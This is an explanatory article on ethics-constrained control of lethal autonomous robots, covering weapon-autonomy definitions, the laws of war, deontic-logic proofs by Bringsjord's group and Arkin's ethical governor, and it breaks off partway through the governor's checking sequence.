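# Ethics-Constrained Control of Lethal Autonomous Robots: Transparent and Inscrutable Designs

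## Weapons that choose targets, the rules they must keep, and what it means to inspect a decision

Ethics-constrained control of lethal autonomous robots is a field of research on armed machines that check each use of force against ethical and legal rules before acting. Researchers have published designs since about 2005, beginning with programs written in formal logic. Lawyers, philosophers and other computer scientists have disputed nearly every part of the idea, including whether a program can apply the laws of war. Neural networks, which learn from data, now handle most of the perception and much of the steering in these machines, and people find them far harder to interpret than written rules.

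Suppose an armed drone is circling over a town. Its software picks out a truck, rates it a 90 percent match for a mobile rocket launcher, and proposes to fire. The truck is 60 metres from a hospital. Whether to allow the shot depends on whether the truck is a launcher or a delivery lorry with pipes on its roof, who is standing near it, and what the warhead would do to a wall 60 metres away. It also depends on whether the hospital is in use, whether anyone is shooting from it, and whether the truck will drive into open country in ten minutes, so that little would be lost by waiting. The mission's orders about hospitals matter too, as does the launcher's importance to the battle. A map can supply the hospital's position and sensors can estimate the number of bystanders, but somebody has to judge how much the launcher is worth.

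The case is invented, but in real wars too, protected buildings stand next to military ones, which is a problem whether a person or a program does the aiming. During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### Who picks the target

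States have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and much of the public debate uses the American one. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." (The 2012 version had "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, and both wordings still circulate.) The directive also covers non-lethal force, so "lethal" narrows the class to weapons that can kill.

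A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still track and identify targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer to impact by itself. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. The Department of Defense counts this as a kind of autonomous weapon because it needs no further input once someone has switched it on. The Congressional Research Service describes the human as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones.

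If an operator looked at the video and chose the truck, the drone is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. If the drone found the truck and will fire unless someone presses a stop button, it is operator-supervised. If it does this with nobody watching, it is fully autonomous. An automatic legal check could be useful in all three cases. Even an operator who chose the truck five minutes ago may not have seen an ambulance that has just pulled up beside it.

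The boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis on a US national-security law site, describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt individual tanks across the area, it is unclear whether anyone selected those targets.

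A weapon's technical capacity does not determine its category either. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters without help in the early 1990s, and Just Security treats it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator makes the final decision to strike, so in practice they operate semi-autonomously. The evidence on Russia's V2U drone, in use since early 2025, is less clear. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets with no operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, also describes the V2U as fully autonomous but elsewhere states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the platform itself.

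CSIS would also extend the definition to software that commands weapons from a distance. If a program merges sensor feeds, chooses the truck and sends a drone to hit it, the autonomous weapon would be the program rather than the drone. This matters for designing legal checks, because a check inside the drone may run too late to examine how the truck was chosen. The American definition may yet change in this direction. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, though the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

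### What the law requires of the shot

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, bind whoever uses the weapon. Many of the modern written rules on targeting come from a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders for a given mission, and they may be stricter than the law but never looser.

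| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such | The launcher is a lawful target; the ambulance behind it is not |
| Military necessity | Use force only where it helps to defeat the enemy and the law does not otherwise forbid it | Nobody may shell a captured, empty village out of revenge |
| Proportionality | Hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military advantage expected | One parked launcher does not justify bringing down a full hospital ward |
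| Precautions | Take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians | The drone waits until the truck reaches open road |
| Rules of engagement | Follow the orders for this mission | No shot within 200 metres of a hospital without the brigade commander's approval |

Some of these rules look as if a programmer could write them directly into code. The 200-metre order is the clearest example, since the program needs only a map, a distance and a record of approvals. The rule against attacking hospitals is harder to program because it has an exception. A hospital loses its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts outside its medical work, such as firing from the roof. Even then, the attacker must normally give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply, but the rule doesn't specify how long that is.

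A tank column in a desert is easy to identify as a military target, but distinction is hard when a man in ordinary clothes is carrying something long. Under the 1977 treaty, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers this presumption, so the designer has to choose a threshold, such as a 90 or 99 percent match.

Proportionality calls for the most judgement. Suppose engineers estimate a 5 percent chance that the blast will bring down part of a ward with 40 people inside. The expected harm is 0.05 × 40, or two people killed or hurt. A computer can do this calculation instantly and refine the estimate with better blast models. But whether two is excessive for one launcher depends on what the launcher is doing, how soon it will fire again and what it is aiming at, and the law gives no formula for weighing patients against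 launchers. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, concluded that no known ethical governor (a separate component that checks each proposed use of force and can block it) could make the inference that proportionality requires. This is an assessment of the field rather than a proof, so it doesn't rule out a later design that could do better.

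Rules of engagement allow some of this judgement to be made in advance. If a commander forbids any shot with an expected civilian toll above one, the drone's computer can compare two numbers instead of judging whether the harm would be excessive. But a person chose that limit weeks earlier, without seeing this truck. It will block some lawful attacks and allow others that a careful officer on the spot would have refused.

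### Written rules and learned behaviour

Engineers can build the component that decides in two basic ways. They can write down symbols and rules, such as "hospital", "distance" and "forbid", and have a program reason with them. Or they can build a learned controller, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error.

A rule for the hospital case might look like this:

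```
Rule 14
IF    distance(truck, hospital) < 200 metres
AND   commander_approval = no
THEN  forbid fire
```

When the drone proposes its shot, the program finds a distance of 60 metres and no approval, applies rule 14 and blocks the weapon. A person who has never programmed can follow these steps. A constraint is a machine-readable rule that forbids or requires an action under stated conditions. Nallur lists two advantages of constraint systems: they can report which constraint stopped an action, and they offer mathematical certainty that the system will never reach a forbidden state. That certainty applies only to the world as the program represents it. If the map labels the hospital as a warehouse, the drone can hit the hospital while satisfying every constraint. The designer must also decide beforehand which rules to include, which Nallur considers the deeper weakness because war produces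 situations that nobody listed.

A toy neural network for the same decision might contain this:

```
a     = max(0,  1.7·match − 0.8·dist + 0.4·people − 0.2)
b     = max(0, −0.6·match + 2.1·dist + 0.9·people − 0.5)
score = 1.2·a − 2.3·b − 0.3
fire if score is above 0
```

Here "match" is the resemblance to a launcher, "dist" is the distance from the hospital in hundreds of metres, and "people" is the number of bystanders in tens. A training procedure, not an engineer, set the network's numbers by adjusting them gradually until the outputs agreed with a set of past decisions. With a match of 0.9, a distance of 0.6 and three bystanders (0.3), *a* is 0.97, *b* is 0.49 and the score is about −0.26, so the network blocks the shot, as rule 14 did.

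If the truck is moved closer to the hospital, to 40 metres, and nothing else changes, the score rises to about 0.9 and the drone fires. Being near a hospital raises the score when it should lower it. Training could easily produce this error. If the enemy often hid launchers beside hospitals, most of the trucks near hospitals in the training records would be launchers, and the network would learn that pattern. This network has only eleven numbers, so a patient reader can find the fault by hand. The same mistake in rule 14 would be a "greater than" sign where a "less than" sign belongs, which a reviewer could spot at a glance. Working networks have millions or billions of numbers and often take in raw images, so they have no line marked "hospital" for a reviewer to check.

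Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, has similar properties. The program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. Nallur points out that the designer doesn't have to commit to a definite ethical stance, but the designer must still write the reward, and the program can learn only from what its sensors detect.

Real designs can mix the two approaches. Applying Rule 14 requires identifying the object as a truck and the building as a hospital, which is now commonly done by a neural network. The rule is still readable, but no one can fully inspect how the network made those identifications.

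### Four meanings of transparency

People who ask for a "transparent" weapon may want any of several properties, and a weapon can have one without the others. The American directive requires technologies and data sources to be transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel, but its glossary does not define these terms.

Readable code means that a person can open the program and understand its rules. It does not guarantee a record of what happened on a given day. If a drone running rule 14 keeps no log, investigators know what the program would do with correct inputs, but not what distance the drone measured. Readable code also does not guarantee that people can predict what the program will do, since a few thousand readable rules can interact in ways their writers never worked out.

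A decision trace is the record of the inputs, rules and inferences that led to one action. For example, a trace might show a distance of 60 metres, no approval, and that rule 14 therefore blocked the action. An investigator can check each step against the evidence. A neural network can also log its inputs and all its internal numbers, but that log contains no reasons a person could follow.

The same program, or a second one, can also produce an explanation after the event. It might report that the drone held fire "because the truck was close to a hospital". That explanation is plausible and reassuring, but it is false for the toy network, where closeness to the hospital pushed the decision towards firing. Such an explanation is useful only to the extent that someone has tested it against what the system computes, for instance by moving the truck and checking how the score changes.

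Predictable behaviour requires the least knowledge of what goes on inside the system. If a drone has held fire near every hospital in 10,000 varied test scenes, a commander has grounds to expect it to do the same tomorrow, even if no one can explain why it does so. Those grounds are only as good as the match between the tests and combat conditions. The toy network would have passed if every test had put the truck at 60 metres or more.

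In the debate over these weapons, "transparent" mainly means that a person can read and check a design's steps from input to action. People can observe the outputs of an inscrutable design but cannot find the reasons for them by examining how it works. Researchers disagree over whether a lethal weapon may be inscrutable. Those who object argue that a commander must answer for the strike and a court may examine it afterwards. Some who would allow it argue that good conduct under hard testing is what protects people who must not be attacked, such as hospital patients, and that human soldiers cannot reliably explain their own split-second decisions either.

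The other long-running dispute is about where a machine's ethics should come from. One camp wants to write moral and legal principles in formal logic, so that a program can prove an action permissible before taking it. This presupposes codifiability, the claim that a finite set of explicit rules can capture correct moral judgement. The other camp doubts that people judge this way and would base the machine's ethics on human psychology, including the intuitions, emotions and remembered cases that people use. To apply a word like "excessive", the first camp needs a definition, while the second would study how experienced people decide many cases and model that.

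Readable machines can draw on human judgement as well as logic. An early medical program by Anderson and colleagues, which Nallur describes, derived general rules from training cases. The rules were meant to be acceptable to trained medical ethicists, and the program gave nurses its advice along with the reasoning behind it. It only advised, and its makers never tried it on a ward.

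## Ethics as logic a machine can prove, 2005–2006

Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, proposed that a robot should act only when there is a proof in formal logic that its ethical code permits the action. Their first paper on this, *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, appeared in the 2005 autumn symposium papers of AAAI, an American society for AI research. Their longer paper, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), set out the general method and applied it to an imaginary hospital ward. They also considered war robots, and expected a code for them to forbid harm to non-combatants except perhaps in very special cases.

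### Permission by proof

*Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, a slide talk by Bringsjord (2006), breaks the method into four steps. People choose an ethical theory or a set of rules. They translate it into a deontic logic, a formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Programmers implement the logic's rules of inference on a computer. The robot may then take an action only if the computer can prove it permissible, with a proof that people can read in ordinary English. The robot must also do whatever the ethical code makes obligatory, unless obligations tie or conflict.

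Besides the ethical code, the program needs general truths (for example, if A happens after B and B after C, then A happens after C) and local facts, such as the hospital's floor plan. If it can't determine whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and human overseers work on the question with an interactive reasoning program. This makes the method stricter than a list of prohibitions. A rule against firing within 200 metres of a hospital doesn't restrict any other shot, whereas a robot that needs a proof of permission can't fire in a situation its code doesn't cover.

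Bringsjord and colleagues preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every trial and still fail on the next case. In the talk, Bringsjord called logic "our only hope". In the paper, he and his colleagues said only that they saw no other workable approach, without ruling one out. They also argued that ethicists already work this way, by stating principles and drawing inferences from them, though Bello and Bringsjord later turned to psychology for an account of how ordinary people judge.

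People can check a proof only if they can follow it. Many automatic provers use a technique called resolution, whose output few non-specialists can read. The Rensselaer group chose natural deduction, in which one assumes something, draws out the consequences, and gives up the assumption if they contradict each other, much as a mathematician would.

### The logic of ought

Deontic logic became an academic field with a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, according to McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, a survey of the field. Logicians write its operators in several ways. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, use OB, PE and IM, where *p* stands for any statement, ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then":

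```
OB p    p is obligatory
PE p    p is permitted     same as ¬OB ¬p  (not-p is not obligatory)
IM p    p is forbidden     same as OB ¬p   (not-p is obligatory)
```

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds two axioms to ordinary logic:

```
K    OB(p → q) → (OB p → OB q)
D    OB p → PE p
```

Under axiom K, if it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and *p* ought to be, then *q* ought to be. Under axiom D, whatever is obligatory is permitted, so *p* and not-*p* can never both be obligatory. Another rule makes anything provable by logic alone obligatory, but it matters little in practice. The system deliberately omits the axiom OB *p* → *p*, because people break their obligations. For example, a driver may owe a parking fine and never pay it.

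Suppose a drone ought to hold fire (*h*), and it ought to be that if it holds fire it reports the target to its commander (*r*). A program can prove that the report is permissible:

```
1   OB h                premise
2   OB(h → r)           premise
3   OB h → OB r         from 2, by K
4   OB r                from 1 and 3
5   PE r                from 4, by D
```

Logicians interpret these formulas with possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Each world has at least one ideal alternative, in which everyone does what the norms of that world require. OB *p* is true if *p* holds in all the ideal alternatives, and PE *p* is true if *p* holds in at least one.

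Standard deontic logic expresses what ought to be the case, but not who should bring it about. A robot's rules have to specify which duties are the robot's. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which has one operator for "this agent sees to it that *p*" and another for "this agent ought to see to it that *p*".

### Two robots in a hospital

The example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very costly drug can control.

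Each robot can do one bad thing. R1 can switch off the life support without authorisation, to provide organs for five people who will otherwise soon die (the action *term*). R2 can hold back the painkiller to save the hospital money (*delay*). Four ethical codes are available:

| Code | Duty of R1 | Duty of R2 |
|---|---|---|
| J | Switch off life support | None stated |
| J* (J and one more duty) | Switch off life support | Delay the painkiller |
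| O | None stated | Do not delay the painkiller |
| O* (O and one more duty) | Do not switch off life support | Do not delay the painkiller |

J is a harsh utilitarian code that sacrifices one patient for five others. O is closer to common sense, but covers only the second robot. The authors also ranked the four possible results, with symbols in place of numbers so as not to presuppose that ethics is a matter of adding up utility:

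| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps life support on | Gives the painkiller | +!! (best) |
| Keeps life support on | Delays the painkiller | − |
| Switches life support off | Gives the painkiller | −! |
| Switches life support off | Delays the painkiller | −!! (worst) |

The program then takes each code in turn and asks whether the best outcome follows from it. J and J* fail at once because both tell R1 to switch off the life support. Code O is the instructive failure. It makes R2 give the painkiller, and R1 may well leave the life support alone, in which case everything turns out fine. But nothing in O requires this, so the −! outcome remains possible and no proof of +!! exists. Only O* closes the gap:

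```
1   O* is in force                            the overseers' choice
2   O is in force                             from 1 (O* includes O)
3   R2 ought to see to it that ¬delay         from 2
4   R1 ought to see to it that ¬term          from 1
5   R2 sees to ¬delay, R1 sees to ¬term       from 3 and 4, if the robots do their duty
6   the outcome is +!!                        from 5, by the ranking
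```

Line 5 needs an extra premise, because in deontic logic a duty to do something does not imply that anyone does it. Bringsjord and colleagues assumed that the robots always meet their "stringent" obligations, roughly those that they are obliged to have. They treated the duties in the codes as stringent and relied on human oversight and the interactive reasoning program to justify that step. Without the extra premise, the proof stops at line 4, which shows only that the two robots ought to behave well.

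Eight years later, the German researchers Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) tested the example with an automatic prover called Hyper. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, they rewrote it in standard deontic logic, which they considered essentially the same as Horty's, and translated the result into a form Hyper could process. They then used Hyper to search for a situation in which O* is in force but some ideal world lacks the best outcome. Hyper proved that no such situation exists in 0.048 seconds, or 2.596 seconds including part of the translation. Further tests showed that J, J* and O do not guarantee the best outcome.

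This confirms the logic of the example with an independent program, but it proves slightly less than the original because it concerns only ideal worlds. If O* is in force, the best outcome *ought* to come about, but whether it does still depends on the robots.

### What the proof leaves open

A proof of this kind guarantees the good outcome if the code is in force, the facts are as stated and the robots do their duty. This is useful because a failure like code O's is easy to miss among several hundred rules, and a prover can find it without anyone having to imagine the particular accident. Furbach and colleagues used the same prover to check whether a set of norms contradicts itself and whether a new norm adds anything to the old ones.

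The proof does not cover the choice of ethical code. Under J, the same program would establish that R1 ought to switch off the life support, and a robot running J would pass its ethical check while killing its patient. Bringsjord and colleagues accepted this. They expressed no preference among ethical theories and were content for overseers to mix them, for example with utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and strict duties for mercy killing. In the example, people also ranked the outcomes before the program ran. If an overseer had ranked saving five lives above saving one, the table would have been different and the program would have recommended a different code.

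Someone also has to translate the ethical code from English into formulas, and it is easy to make mistakes. In the draft paper, the formula for J* gives R2 the duty to delay the painkiller, but the English version beside it gives that duty to R1. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report that language models now write usable first drafts of such translations, which a prover can test for unwanted consequences. A person must still judge whether the formulas mean what the English meant.

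The hospital robots also never have to work out from a camera image who is in pain, because the example supplies that information. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found the same limitation in the later systems they surveyed, whose case studies either used very simple ways of turning evidence into logical statements or took the statements from an outside source. For a weapon, establishing the facts is most of the difficulty, since a flawless proof that assumes a truck is carrying a rocket launcher is no help if the truck is carrying pipes.

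Time is a further limit. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a code and its background facts to total no more than about four million formulas, and thought that reasoning programs could already handle that many quickly enough. The 2014 result, though fast, involved two robots with one optional action each, so it is weak evidence about millions of formulas. Faster computers will not remove every limit. The version of Horty's logic in the hospital example is decidable, meaning that a program can in principle answer every question in it. But the group expected real applications to need richer logics, encoded in first-order logic, which allows statements about "all" and "some" objects. No program can answer every question in first-order logic, and a search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end.

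An engineer can set a deadline and treat the lack of a proof by then as a "no". This is cautious for a drone deciding whether to shoot. It is much less safe for a missile in flight that must turn away from a bus, because action is required. Calling in human overseers has the same drawback, since a missile can't wait for them to confer, as a hospital often can.

Bringsjord and colleagues also wrote that nobody should deploy robots in life-or-death situations where ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in clear English. Anyone who doubts that a finite set of rules can capture proportionality could accept every theorem in the paper and still conclude from this advice that nobody should deploy the robots.

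### Duties that arise after a wrong

Bringsjord and colleagues themselves raised the paper's most serious technical problem. Their method requires robots to take only permissible actions, but it has no provision for situations in which somebody has already broken a duty. Such situations will arise even if the robots never break a duty, because the people they work with will. Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic handles these cases badly. Bringsjord and colleagues retold his puzzle with a surgeon, and it applies equally well to war.

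A patrol ought not to harm civilians. If it harms none, it ought to keep its medical team at the base, where its own wounded need them. If it does harm civilians, it ought to send the team to help. The patrol has harmed civilians. These four statements are perfectly consistent, and it is obvious what the patrol should do next. Let *h* mean that the patrol harms civilians and *a* that it sends aid:

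```
1   OB ¬h               it ought not to harm civilians
2   OB(¬h → ¬a)         it ought to be that, if it harms none, it sends no aid
3   h → OB a            if it harms civilians, it ought to send aid
4   h                   it has harmed civilians

5   OB ¬a               from 1 and 2, by K
6   OB a                from 3 and 4
7   contradiction       5 and 6 together violate D
```

In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that may act on any proof of permission could now prove that it may shell the village. Deleting axiom D does not help much because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, a single conflict of duties still makes everything both obligatory and forbidden without it.

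The obvious remedy is to write the conditionals differently, since "if … then it ought" can put the OB either around the whole conditional or only around its second half. Benzmüller and colleagues ran all four combinations through a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs and searches for counterexamples. In terms of the patrol, their results were:

| Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
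| OB(¬h → ¬a) | h → OB a | Contradiction |
| OB(¬h → ¬a) | OB(h → a) | 3 follows from 1 |
| ¬h → OB ¬a | h → OB a | 2 follows from 4 |
| ¬h → OB ¬a | OB(h → a) | Both of the above |

The last three versions are consistent, but some of their duties are vacuous. OB(*h* → *a*) is true merely because no ideal world contains any harm. For the same reason, OB(*h* → ¬*a*) is also true, meaning it ought to be that if the patrol harms civilians, it sends no aid. OB(*h* → *a*) is therefore not an acceptable translation of a duty to help the wounded.

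Many logicians respond by making obligation conditional from the start. They write OB(*a* | *h*) for "*a* is obligatory given *h*" and rank possible worlds from better to worse. The conditional obligation is true if *a* holds in all the best worlds where *h* holds, which is the definition in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023). For the patrol, a sensible ranking would be:

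1. no harm, and the medical team stays at the base
2. no harm, and the team goes out anyway
3. harm, and the team goes to help
4. harm, and the team stays at the base

In the best world of all, no civilians are harmed, so the patrol ought not to harm them. In the best world without harm, the team stays at the base, so it ought to stay there if the patrol harms no civilians. In the best world with harm, the team goes out, so it ought to go out if the patrol does harm civilians. All three duties hold without contradiction, even though the patrol has harmed civilians.

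The drawback is that a robot can no longer freely infer an unconditional duty from a conditional one. McNamara and Prakken point out that OB(*a* | *h*) does not yield OB *a* even when *h* is true, and adding a rule that allows this inference can bring the contradiction back. A programmer could have the robot determine only what is best given everything it knows. But the answer may change with each new fact. A duty to send help may lapse if the road is mined, for example, so someone has to rank the worlds in enough detail to account for such facts.

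Another proposal ties duties to time, so that the patrol has a duty to avoid harm until the harm is done and a duty to help afterwards. This works for the patrol, but McNamara and Prakken describe a puzzle in which two duties apply at the same moment, so timing cannot separate them. Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently. In a routine military version, a drone ought not to hit a house full of civilians, but if it is going to do so, it ought to use the smaller warhead. In standard deontic logic, a drone that will hit the house ought to hit it with the smaller warhead, which implies that it ought to hit the house. Ranking the worlds does handle this case, because the best of the worlds in which the drone hits the house is one where it uses the smaller warhead.

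Gupta and colleagues treat norms as constraints in answer set programming, a style of logic programming in which constraints rule out any possible world that violates them. They report that this resolves the old paradoxes, and they show how a program can include or leave out conflicting norms. The programmer then has to specify when each norm applies. Bringsjord's group moved on to a larger language, the deontic cognitive event calculus, which appears in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

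José Carmo and Andrew Jones have worked on a more elaborate answer since the 1990s. They separate ideal duties from actual duties, which depend on the facts that are already fixed. Ideally, the patrol harms nobody and its team stays at the base, but its actual duty is to send the team. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind of duty should guide action. If both should, the patrol again has instructions it cannot follow. The natural reply is that a robot should follow its actual duties, which requires the logic to get those duties right.

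*Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, April 2026) proved that the latest version of Carmo and Jones's system sometimes gets contrary-to-duty obligations wrong. Suppose a student can get an A, B, C or D. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and given that it is C or D, it ought to be C. The axioms allow loosening both duties to "A or C" and merging the two cases, so the grade ought to be A or C whatever happens. If an A is then ruled out, the student has a duty to get a C, although a B is still possible. If the grades are replaced with zero, one, two and three civilian deaths, a robot that can no longer avoid killing someone has a duty to kill two people rather than one. Each axiom looks reasonable on its own, and Kjos-Hanssen found the flaw by studying the output of a computer algebra program.

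## Arkin's ethical governor, 2006–2009

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began designing a legal check for armed robots while the Rensselaer group was proving theorems about hospital robots. His main result, an ethical governor, sits between a robot's controller and its weapons and blocks any shot that breaks a stored rule. Its logic is much simpler than Bringsjord's, but Arkin's group built a working prototype and ran it on a simulated drone that carried bombs and missiles and had to avoid harming civilians.

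### The Army grant

According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. He spent the first year surveying opinion about lethal robots, the second designing a system, and the third building and testing it. Arkin called the proposal a hard sell. When he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting, he was surprised that nobody ridiculed him. The grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Department of Defense.

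The survey was an online questionnaire for roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and the general public. Arkin gave the results in his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009). Fifty-six percent of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, and 69 percent thought robots would make wars easier to start. But 59 percent thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical, and 66 percent wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to technology, and only 11 percent were women, so the figures are a poor guide to wider public opinion.

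### Could a robot behave better than a soldier?

Arkin hypothesized that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than people currently do. He stated this hypothesis to the *New York Times* in 2008 and argued for it in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the book that came out of the project. He didn't expect robots to be perfect, and he didn't think the machines of the time were good enough.

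Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an essay based mainly on the book, gave six reasons why robots might behave more ethically than human soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it can't reliably identify someone as an enemy. It could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls. It can work without fear or anger. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to an existing belief, which may have contributed to the US Navy shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could combine information from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working beside soldiers could also watch for violations and report them.

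Some of these advantages don't depend on autonomy. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone is in no physical danger either and can wait just as long before firing. Engineers can also show the same radar picture on a soldier's screen. Arkin replied that killing from a great distance can make people less aware that anyone is dying, and that abuses had already occurred with human operators directly in charge of Predator and Reaper drones. He also expected future weapons to be too fast and too numerous for people to direct.

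For evidence about soldiers, he drew on a survey by the Army Surgeon General's office. Between August and October 2006, its team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines serving in Iraq. Arkin's list of the findings includes these:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
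| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking them, stealing from them or needlessly damaging their property. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life or to get important information about insurgents. Just under 10 percent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

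When the military released the findings, the acting Army surgeon general, Major General Gale Pollock, said good leadership had kept troops from acting on such thoughts (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). That may be true of torture, but it can't be true of all the misconduct in the survey, since one respondent in ten admitted to some.

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, published somewhat different figures from the same survey. In theirs, 44 percent of soldiers said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, whereas Arkin's list implies 55 percent. They also found that conduct could change quickly. One brigade in Iraq received 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, in which leaders used scenes from films such as *Platoon* to start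 discussions with their own troops. The share of soldiers who reported needlessly damaging private property fell from 13.6 percent in a sample of the brigade before the training to 5.0 percent in a new sample about three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent.

The study had no untrained group for comparison, and the soldiers may have learned which answers their commanders wanted. Still, the study is evidence against Arkin's conclusion that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even trained ones, to follow the laws of war in battle. If an hour of discussion can cut misconduct by more than half, robots have to outperform soldiers who are better trained than those surveyed in 2006.

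The survey is also a poor match for the machine Arkin built. Troops on the ground do most of the kicking, stealing and wrecking of property, and a program that checks a drone's missiles can't prevent any of it. Many of the troops would not report violations, which supports Arkin's hope that robots would report them more directly. But the survey covers only humans, so it can't show that a robot would do better.

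### How the governor checks a shot

Arkin took the name from the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. In the prototype, an ordinary robot controller flies the drone and proposes attacks, and the governor checks every proposal before it reaches the weapons. If a proposal breaks a rule, the governor blocks it or substitutes an acceptable alternative, and notifies the planning software and the operator. Because the governor is an add-on, engineers could in principle attach it to a controller that nobody fully understands.

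Each rule is a record with several fields. The one for cultural sites looks like this, with the full description shortened:

```
Type                Prohibition
Origin              Laws of war
Brief description   Cultural Proximity Prohibition
Full description    No attacks on cultural property, such as
                    buildings for religion, art or science
Active              Yes
Logical form        TargetDiscriminated AND
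                    TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

"Discriminated" means that the software has identified the target with enough certainty. The program uses only the logical form to test a shot, and the descriptions are for people. The English description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula forbids attacks on anything near it, and another part of the program has to define "near". The full format has one more field, which sorts rules under headings such as military necessity and proportionality. The "active" field lets a commander switch on only the rules that a mission needs.

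The design stores the laws of war in long-term memory because they rarely change and apply to every mission. Changing the stored laws requires two keys, meaning authorisation from two people. Short-term memory holds the rules for one mission, such as the boundaries of its kill zones (areas where commanders have allowed attacks). The laws of war supply only prohibitions, while rules of engagement can also supply obligations.

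Before the governor can apply any rule, the perception software has to assign each possible target a pair (*p*, λ), where *p* is a class such as "combatant" and λ is the certainty of that classification. People set a minimum certainty τ for each class before the mission. If τ is 0.95 for combatants, the robot may not attack a figure labelled (combatant, 0.87), but it can manoeuvre to get better evidence. The 1977 treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough to protect a person, so whoever sets τ decides.

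A component called the evidence generator then turns data from the drone's sensors, the proposed action, the mission map and outside intelligence into plain assertions, such as "target within kill zone" or "target near a medical facility". It rebuilds the list each time the controller proposes an action. This step loses some information, because once a target counts as discriminated, a certainty of 0.951 has the same effect on the rules as 0.999. The group had not yet settled how to combine outside reports with the drone's own sensor data, although it expected to use probabilities.

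The governor then works through a fixed sequence:

```
While the mission is authorised, military necessity exists
and a person has accepted responsibility:

1  Is the target discriminated?           No:  hold fire
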